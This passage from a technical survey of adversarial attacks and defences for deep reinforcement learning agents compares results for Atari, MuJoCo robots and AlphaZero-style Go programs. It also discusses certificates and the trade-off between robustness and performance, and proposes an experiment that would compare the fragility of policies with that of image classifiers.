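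max { max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

where a* is the agent's choice on the true screen, and the inner maximum is over the permitted screens ŝ and the other actions a. The penalty stops falling once a* leads by at least c, a small constant, on every permitted screen.

The third defence is ATLA, short for alternating training with learned adversaries, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021. Throughout training, PPO updates the agent and the adversary in turn, keeping one fixed while it updates the other. The agent therefore faces an adversary that keeps adapting to it.

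Some ATLA agents also have a recurrent memory, because a sequence of observations can reveal an attack that is undetectable from a single observation. In a small grid world, an adversary that shifted the agent's observed position by one square made it walk into a trap repeatedly. The agent's policy was computed exactly, without a neural network, so network error did not cause the failure. A controller with eight memory states almost cancelled the effect of the attack, but Zhang and colleagues had computed it for that one adversary, and a different one might have defeated it.

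### The same agents under different attacks

The table gives mean returns over 50 episodes from the 2021 experiments. The l∞ budget is 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for Ant. "Critic training" means training under the critic attack of Pattanaik and colleagues.

| Agent | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, undefended PPO | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
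| Hopper, critic training | 2,755 | 2,265 | 1,395 | 1,219 | 291 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Hopper, ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 | 3,165 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 |
| Ant, undefended PPO | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| Ant, ATLA alone | 4,894 | 4,541 | 1,891 | 842 | 33 |
| Ant, ATLA with memory | 5,612 | 5,390 | 3,903 | 1,096 | 716 |
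| Ant, ATLA with memory and penalty | 5,359 | 5,366 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 |

On Hopper, the agent with critic training scores higher than the undefended agent under Robust Sarsa (1,219 versus 794) but lower under the learned adversary (291 versus 636). Critic training would therefore seem to help if Robust Sarsa were the strongest attack tested. SA-PPO's good result under MAD is unsurprising, because its training reduces the same quantity that MAD is designed to increase.

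On Ant, the best ATLA variant earns 3,765 under attack, mostly because of its SA-PPO-style penalty. ATLA alone earns 33, and adding memory raises this only to 716. The penalty makes the network less sensitive to its inputs, which Zhang and colleagues found more effective on Ant, with its 111 measurements, than on smaller robots. On Hopper, which has only 11, they couldn't match ATLA by strengthening SA-PPO's penalty. With the strongest penalty they tried, the agent earned only 1,436 even without an attack.

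The figure of 3,765 didn't survive long, because PA-AD later lowered the return of what appears to be the same agent to 220.

### How to test a defence

Zhang and colleagues tested each agent with six types of attack, including the 100 to 200 learned adversaries mentioned earlier, and reported its lowest return. The learned attack wasn't always the strongest. The best ATLA agent on HalfCheetah had a return of 5,058 under its strongest learned adversary but 4,806 under Robust Sarsa, so a test needs to include both types of attack.

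To reduce the effect of luck in training, they ranked the 21 agents from each method by their lowest return under random noise, the critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa. They then trained the learned adversaries against only the median agent. Training 100 adversaries against each of the 21 agents would have taken 2,100 runs per method and task. However, the median agent under these four weaker attacks may not be the median under a learned one.

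Choosing the strongest of many adversaries can slightly exaggerate the damage. Suppose 200 equally strong adversaries each play 50 episodes, and returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 791, as they did for SA-PPO on Hopper. Each adversary's average return then has a standard error of about 112, and the lowest of the 200 averages will typically be about 300 below the true value by chance. Rerunning the chosen adversary on new episodes removes this bias.

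The attack should also suit the defence. For example, an agent with memory should be tested against an adversary that also has memory. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked their most robust SA-DQN agents with 50 steps of PGD as well as the usual ten, and the extra steps did not lower the scores further. The rival defence in the same comparison was tested with only four steps, so its published scores may overstate its robustness.

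An attacker who does better with less information is a warning sign. On Ant, SA-PPO earned a reward of 4,662 when MAD used its own gradients, but only 4,079 when the attacker ran MAD on a network trained to imitate the agent and applied the resulting perturbations to the original. The gap is too large to be chance, so the first attack must have missed more harmful perturbations, perhaps because the largest change in action isn't the most damaging one.

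### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can change a particular decision. The calculation covers all permitted observations at once and finds a lower bound on the chosen action's lead over the other actions. If that action leads by 0.30 on the true screen, and permitted changes can reduce the lead by at most 0.25, the choice is certain to stay the same. The bound can be lower than the smallest lead actually possible, so the calculation may fail to certify a decision that is safe.

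Zhang and colleagues certified decisions of SA-DQN agents against perturbations with an l∞ budget of one grey level. The table shows the version of SA-DQN that uses certification bounds during training.

| Game | No attack | 50-step PGD | Decisions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,235 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,678 | 47.5% |

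If every decision in an episode has a certificate, the attacker can't change the first action, so the game reaches the same second state, and so on to the end, which guarantees the return too. In those episodes of Pong and Freeway, a learned adversary with the same budget would also fail, even though the experiments tested only PGD.

BankHeist has no such guarantee, although only about one decision in 60 lacks a certificate. A single changed action could take the game into states where nobody has checked the agent's decisions. In RoadRunner, more than half of the decisions lack a certificate, so the main evidence of robustness is that PGD attacks failed.

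Another version of SA-DQN, trained with PGD instead of bounds, had no certified decisions in any of the four games but still scored 21 in Pong under attack.

The guarantee also applies only to perturbations within the budget. Shifting the whole screen by one pixel can change individual pixel values by far more than one grey level, so these certificates don't cover it.

For robots, a certificate can bound how much an attack changes an action, but not how much return the robot loses. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues judged that return could not be certified for most reinforcement learning tasks because the dynamics and rewards are too complex.

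### What robustness costs

Training against the strongest available adversary can produce an agent that is robust but performs poorly. Li and colleagues trained PPO agents this way in 2025. Without an attack, these agents' returns were lower than ordinary PPO's by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant. The Ant agent's return fell by less than 4%, from 1,709 to 1,648, under the worst of six attacks, but ordinary PPO's return without an attack was 5,381. An agent that always did nothing would also lose very little, so the percentage lost is misleading unless the normal return is reported with it.

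Li and colleagues argue that if no permitted perturbation changes which action is best, the best ordinary policy is also the best policy under attack, so robustness and performance need not conflict. (The robot in two rooms described earlier doesn't meet this condition, because the attacker could make each room look like the other.) They attribute the difficulty to training. A strong adversary sharply lowers the returns of fragile policies, which may prevent gradient methods from passing through those policies to reach better ones. In a problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies got stuck at a poor solution.

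Their method, BAR-PPO, trains against an adversary that, much like MAD, only tries to change the agent's action probabilities, and mixes in some ordinary training. The next table compares it with three older defences that they retrained. RADIAL-PPO uses bounds similar to those used for certificates, and WocaR-PPO estimates the worst-case return during training. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD. Each agent is the median of 17 runs.

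| Task | PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,254 / 993 | 3,629 / 1,171 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,358 / 2,364 | 4,069 / 1,830 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

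BAR-PPO had the highest return under attack on every task, though its lead over SA-PPO on Hopper is small enough to be chance. It also did better under attack than the agents trained against the strongest adversary. The attacks still reduced its normal return by between 34% on HalfCheetah and 64% on Hopper.

An agent's lowest return also depends on which attacks are tested. Without PA-AD, BAR-PPO's lowest return on Walker2d would have been 4,285 instead of 2,699. ATLA's 3,765 on Ant isn't comparable with BAR-PPO's 2,825, since the 2021 tests didn't include PA-AD.

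### Adjusting the attack to the situation

An attack of fixed strength can be too weak in one place and too strong in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, an agent can lose nearly all its sensor information and still recover. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing almost impossible, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

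They therefore limit each attack so that a good enough policy could still earn

worst return + α · (normal return − worst return)

If the normal return from a state is 100, the worst is 20 and α is 0.6, the agent must still be able to get a return of at least 68 under attack. A critic estimates the return for different attack strengths, and the method searches for the largest strength that meets this condition. It then picks the actual strength at random, usually below this limit but occasionally above it so that the critic also learns about stronger attacks.

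Schott and colleagues tested the method by training an already trained HalfCheetah agent for another 30 million steps under attack. Agents trained against one fixed attack strength were robust mainly at that strength. Training against random strengths gave broader protection, and the new method with α = 0.6 generally did better still, with or without an attack. In some tests, an agent trained specifically for the strength being tested did slightly better than the new method.

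These results come from one task and three training runs per setting. The tests used random noise and one-step gradient attacks, but no learned adversary. The largest l2 budget in the final tests was 0.2, enough to change all 17 measurements by about 0.05 each. Li and colleagues allowed changes of 0.15 on the same robot, although the two studies may scale the measurements differently. The method may be a good way to train robust agents, but it hasn't yet been tested against the attacks that exposed weaknesses in earlier defences.

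The same caution applies to the undefended LunarLander agent in *RoAd-RL*, which kept most of its score under FGSM and PGD. Both attacks choose each perturbation only for its effect on the agent's next action, and an adversary that learns from the result of the whole landing could lower the score further.

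## Are policies more fragile than image classifiers?

Whether policies are more fragile than image classifiers depends on how easily an attacker can change a single decision and how much harm that change does. A policy may be worse than a classifier in one respect and better in the other. An agent whose actions are easy to change may lose little if it can correct itself at the next step, but a single mistake at the edge of a cliff may be disastrous even for an agent that rarely errs.

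### Comparing the budgets

An undefended Atari agent can lose every point when an attacker changes each pixel by at most 1/255, or one grey level. Tests of image classifiers commonly allow changes of up to 4/255 or 8/255, so policies look several times more fragile at first sight.

The classifier budgets are larger because they come from tests of defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers trained to resist attacks, measures how many images a model still labels correctly under a set of four attacks called AutoAttack. It also lists an undefended classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. This classifier labels 94.78% of the images correctly without an attack and 0.00% at 8/255. The result doesn't show how small a budget would have been enough to reduce the score to zero.

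In a second test, with an l2 budget of 0.5, the same undefended network again scores 0.00%. A CIFAR-10 image contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so this budget has the same l2 size as changing every number by 0.5/√3,072 = 0.009, or 2.3 grey levels. An l2 attack can concentrate its changes on the most sensitive pixels, so an even change of 2.3 levels might do less damage. Still, undefended classifiers clearly fail under very small perturbations too.

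Defended classifiers do much better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the RobustBench results for 186 models. The table shows the model with the highest accuracy under attack in each test.

| Images | Budget | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | l∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
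| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | l∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so there may be better ones by now. In a copy from late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model scored 65.87% at 8/255.

Defended agents have improved as well. SA-DQN kept a perfect Pong score at 1/255, and an agent with a diffusion defence kept most of its Freeway score under PGD at 15/255. These scores can't be compared directly with a classifier's 75%, because accuracy counts every wrong label equally, while return reflects only the consequences of wrong actions. The networks also differ greatly in depth. The CIFAR-10 leader at 8/255 is a 94-layer WideResNet, while the Atari policies that Huang and colleagues attacked had three hidden layers.

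Input size doesn't explain why an Atari agent would be easier to attack. In the linear example from earlier, a deliberate pattern of changes moves the output up to √d times as far as random signs do, where d is the number of inputs:

| Network's input | d | √d |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photograph, 224 by 224 in colour | 150,528 | 388 |
| Four Atari frames | 28,224 | 168 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 55 |
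| Humanoid robot's measurements | 376 | 19 |
| Walker2d robot's measurements | 17 | 4 |

By this measure, an Atari policy falls between the two kinds of photograph classifier, and an attacker has the least advantage against robots with few measurements. The figures only compare a deliberate pattern with noise of the same size, so they don't predict how large a perturbation would make a particular network fail.

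Game frames also resemble one another far more than photographs do. This probably explains why Tekgul and colleagues' universal perturbations misled a Pong DQN more easily than a photograph classifier. The similarity makes a policy more vulnerable to one pattern reused on every frame, but not necessarily to a pattern computed for a single frame.

### Many decisions are nearly ties

A policy's decisions may be easier to change than a classifier's because many of the actions available to it are almost equally good. Suppose an agent is 20 steps from a reward of 1, with γ = 0.99. Walking towards the reward is worth 0.99²⁰ = 0.818. Standing still for one step and then walking is worth 0.99²¹ = 0.810. The two Q-values differ by only 1%, so a small error in either can reverse their order. A classifier's training, by contrast, pushes the probability of the correct label towards 1.

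Standing still once reduces this agent's return by 1%. But if the attacker causes the same error at every step, the agent never reaches the reward and loses its entire return. This would fit the result in Freeway, where PGD on every frame lowered the score from 34 to 0, which is the score when the chicken never crosses the road.

The damage to a classifier's accuracy is proportional to the number of changed labels, but 100 changed actions may reduce an agent's total reward by much more or much less than 100 times as much as one does.

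### How errors add up

An attacker who needs only one success gets many chances in an episode. If an attack has a 10% chance of success at each of 20 critical steps, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. In practice, neighbouring observations are alike, so an attack that fails on one often fails on the next. If all 20 attempts succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 10%.

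The same arithmetic applies to a classifier that guides a sequence of decisions. Under attacks of size 8/255, the best defended CIFAR-10 model fails on about a fifth of the images it otherwise labels correctly. Over 20 such images, if the outcomes are independent, at least one attack would succeed about 99% of the time. This part of the danger comes from relying on a network repeatedly when a single error matters, whether or not the network was trained with reinforcement learning.

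How much an error reduces an agent's return depends on whether the agent can recover. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every correct action, with γ = 0.99, so its return without an attack is 100. An attack then makes 1% of its actions wrong. If a wrong action loses only that step's reward, the return falls to 99. If the first wrong action ends all future rewards, as when a robot falls and can't get up, the return falls to about 50. For a classifier, making 1% of the labels wrong always lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

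Many real errors fall between these extremes. Some take the agent into unfamiliar states, where it may make more mistakes. The agent corrects others within a few steps, as the simulated car did when it steered back into its lane.

### What the bound on lost return can guarantee

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that the lost return is at most α times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. This bound has to allow for unrecoverable errors. The table shows how α grows with the discount factor. Both α and the largest possible loss are in multiples of the largest reward, and the last column gives the change in probabilities above which the bound is uninformative.

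| γ | α | Largest possible loss | Uninformative above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | never |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 182 | 20 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 19,802 | 200 | 1% |
| 0.999 | about 2 million | 2,000 | 0.1% |

With γ = 0, only the current decision counts, as for a classifier. If a correct label earns 1 and a wrong one −1, lowering the probability of the correct label by 10 percentage points lowers the expected reward by exactly 0.2, the most the bound allows. As γ approaches 1, the attacker has more steps to attack, and each error can reduce more of the future rewards. These two effects multiply, so α grows roughly with the square of the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), while the largest possible loss grows only in proportion to the horizon.

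The theorem also uses the largest change in any state, including states the agent never visits. For a DQN agent that always takes its top-ranked action, the total variation distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. At γ = 0.99, the bound is therefore useless if the attack can change the action in even one state. Knowing that each decision changes only slightly thus guarantees much less for an agent with a long horizon than for a classifier. This doesn't show that policies are fragile, because the actual loss may be far below the bound.

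### Failure without a neural network

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues distinguished two causes of failure. A neural network may extract the wrong information from an observation, such as the wrong position for the ball in Pong. Or the policy may be poorly suited to unreliable observations, even if it processes them perfectly.

Their grid world isolates the second cause because the agent follows an exact table of the best action in each square. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, while each step into a trap gives a reward of −1. The best attack shifts the agent's reported position by one square, which sends the agent into a trap repeatedly.

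Zhang and colleagues give its reward as minus infinity. This must be an undiscounted total, because with their γ of 0.9 the discounted return can't fall below −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10.

An agent with a correct table can still fail if an attacker falsifies its position. Suppose a trap is immediately to the agent's right, and the attacker reports that the agent is one square lower, where moving right is the best action. The agent follows its table and steps into the trap. Any observer given only the false position would have made the same choice.

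Tests on classifiers normally exclude this kind of failure. Changing each pixel in a photograph of a cat by a few grey levels still leaves a photograph of a cat, so the correct label does not change. The equivalent of the grid-world attack would be to replace the photograph with one of a dog and count "dog" as an error. A comparison that includes such attacks on policies but not on classifiers makes policies look more fragile for a reason unrelated to their networks.

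Zhang and colleagues think the main weakness of Atari agents is probably in the network. They note that a trained Atari policy behaves much like a classifier, since it turns an image into one of a few outputs. For a robot, the two causes are harder to separate, because a slightly wrong reading can still describe a pose the robot could be in.

### Training without labels

The usual defence for a classifier is to perturb its training images and train on them with their original labels, which remain correct. A reinforcement learning agent has no such labels. If an attacker perturbs its observations during training, the agent takes different actions, visits different states and learns different value estimates, so its training data change along with the network.

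Early attempts to copy the classifier defence did poorly. According to Zhang and colleagues, Behzadan and Munir trained DQN agents under attack, but this raised the attacked Pong score only from −21 to −5. Other researchers used a certified defence from image classification to train a network to imitate a DQN, with the DQN's chosen actions as labels. This worked better, which suggests that the lack of labels was part of the problem, although the defence was also different. SA-DQN later did better still in most games without imitation, so labels aren't essential.

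Agents also do not always lose more of their normal performance than classifiers do when they are made robust. Bunzel compared defended classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. At 8/255, the defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unattacked CIFAR-10 images and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. By contrast, the robust agents that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2020 did noticeably better than ordinary ones in several environments, even without an attack.

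### Small changes in learned control

In a control task, a tiny error can grow because each state depends on the last. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this growth with the maximal Lyapunov exponent,

λ = (1/t) ln(distance after t steps / initial distance)

for a very small initial distance and a large t. If λ is negative, two slightly different runs converge. If it is positive, they move apart exponentially until they are as different as the task allows.

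Young and Pugeault trained agents with SAC, TD3 and DreamerV3 on seven simulated control tasks. The three simplest tasks involve moving a point or balancing a pole. In these, λ was negative for SAC and TD3, and feedback from the policy corrected small disturbances, but λ was positive for DreamerV3. In the other four tasks, which involve a two-legged walker or a running "cheetah", λ was positive for all three algorithms.

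For DreamerV3 on the walking task, λ was 0.161. If this is the rate per time step, a difference doubles about every 4 steps and grows 10,000-fold in 57 steps. In one example with a SAC agent, changing the walker's starting torso angle by 0.0005° led to clearly different runs after about 50 steps.

These tests changed the robot's true state, not its observation. But if a single false observation changes the robot's action, the robot also ends up in a slightly different state, and that difference can grow in the same way.

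Two runs can differ without either being worse, because walkers whose steps are out of time with each other can both earn the full reward. DreamerV3 averaged 949 out of 1,000 on the walking task. But a SAC walker that performed well on average lost much of its total reward after some tiny changes to its starting state. To exploit this with one perturbation, an attacker would have to predict which tiny change would cause such a loss. That requires extremely precise knowledge of the robot, because the attacker's prediction errors also grow exponentially.

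Young and Pugeault attribute the instability to the policies because λ was 0 when the robots took no action. This is a weak control, since a robot that does nothing isn't walking. A hand-designed walking controller would better show how much of the sensitivity comes from the learned policy and how much from walking itself.

Training can reduce this sensitivity. Young and Pugeault had DreamerV3 predict three possible futures from the same state and penalised differences between them. This lowered λ in six of the seven tasks, for example from 0.169 to 0.065 when the walker had to stand. In the seventh, where a cart had to swing up a pole, λ rose from 0.015 to 0.024. With random noise in the observations, agents trained this way got more reward than ordinary DreamerV3 agents in four of six tasks and about the same in the other two. An adversarial attack might give a different result.

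### Simple mistakes by strong Go players

In board games, it is easier to tell whether an attack made a decision worse or only changed it. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, attacked four Go programs modelled on AlphaZero. In these programs, a neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search looks ahead before the program chooses a move.

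The attacker adds one or two stones to a Go position without changing who should win. KataGo, a stronger program running 800 search simulations per move, checks that the outcome is unchanged. The attack succeeds only if the target's move then lowers its estimated chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points.

Without search, KataGo's network made such a mistake in at least one position in 92% of games when the attacker could add two stones. The other three networks did so in 96% or 97%. The next table shows the effect of search on KataGo in 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself.

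| Simulations per move | One stone added | Two stones added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network only) | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

A short search didn't help, but 50 simulations gave the program more chances to find the right move. The paper's abstract gives a 58% success rate for losing moves at 50 simulations, but the detailed results give 68% for losing moves and 58% for attacks on the estimated chance of winning.

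A success rate per game is very different from RobustBench's failure rate per image. To attack KataGo's network with the 50-point threshold, Lan and colleagues checked an average of about 128,000 altered positions per game. The network apparently handled most of them correctly, but the attacker succeeded because there were so many to choose from.

Both kinds of attack were also harder in games between players of very unequal strength. The one-stone attack on moves failed in all 20 of the most uneven games, even against the network alone, although this test required a swing of 70 points. When one side is far ahead, a wrong move is less likely to change the winner.

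Three amateur players reviewed 100 of the successful attacks. After brief thought, they recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90% of cases. They could confirm every wrong move made by a network alone, but only 70% of those made after a search. The agents therefore often misread positions that weaker human players could read, much as a classifier mislabels a slightly altered photograph.

Part of the weakness came from the networks relying too heavily on which move had been played last. When Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's output over two orderings of the recent moves, the attack's success rate without search fell from 84% to 58% for one stone and from 100% to 89% for two. They tested single positions, though, and had no systematic way to lead a program into them during a game.

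### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of the experiments described so far trains a policy and a classifier with the same architecture on the same images. An Atari game would suit such a test because software can save the game and restore it exactly:

1. Record many frames from a strong agent's play. For a sample of them, restore the game, try each action once and let the strong agent play on. The average return after each action shows what a wrong choice really costs.
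2. Train three networks with the same architecture, each from at least ten random starts. One is a DQN agent. Another learns to predict the strong agent's actions, using them as fixed labels. The third classifies a fact about the screen, such as which quarter contains the ball.
3. Attack all three on the same recorded frames, and find the smallest perturbation that changes each output. Treat duplicate actions as one, and report frames with one clearly best action separately from near-ties.
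4. Let the DQN agent and the imitator play under attack at equal budgets, with both gradient attacks and learned adversaries. Record how often their actions change and how much return they lose. For comparison, replace the same number of actions at random.

If the DQN agent's decisions change under smaller perturbations than the imitator's, reinforcement learning is probably making them more fragile. If the two are similarly fragile but both are more fragile than the ball classifier, the difference probably comes from the task of choosing actions. Near-ties between actions would then be the first explanation to consider, and the results for frames with one clearly best action would test it.

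If all three networks are equally hard to mislead on recorded frames, any extra damage during play must come from the sequence of decisions. If the rate of changed actions rises as an episode goes on, that would suggest that errors are taking the agent into states where it is weaker. If the rate stays constant but the attack reduces return much more than random errors do, the attack is probably causing errors that are more harmful or that happen at worse moments.
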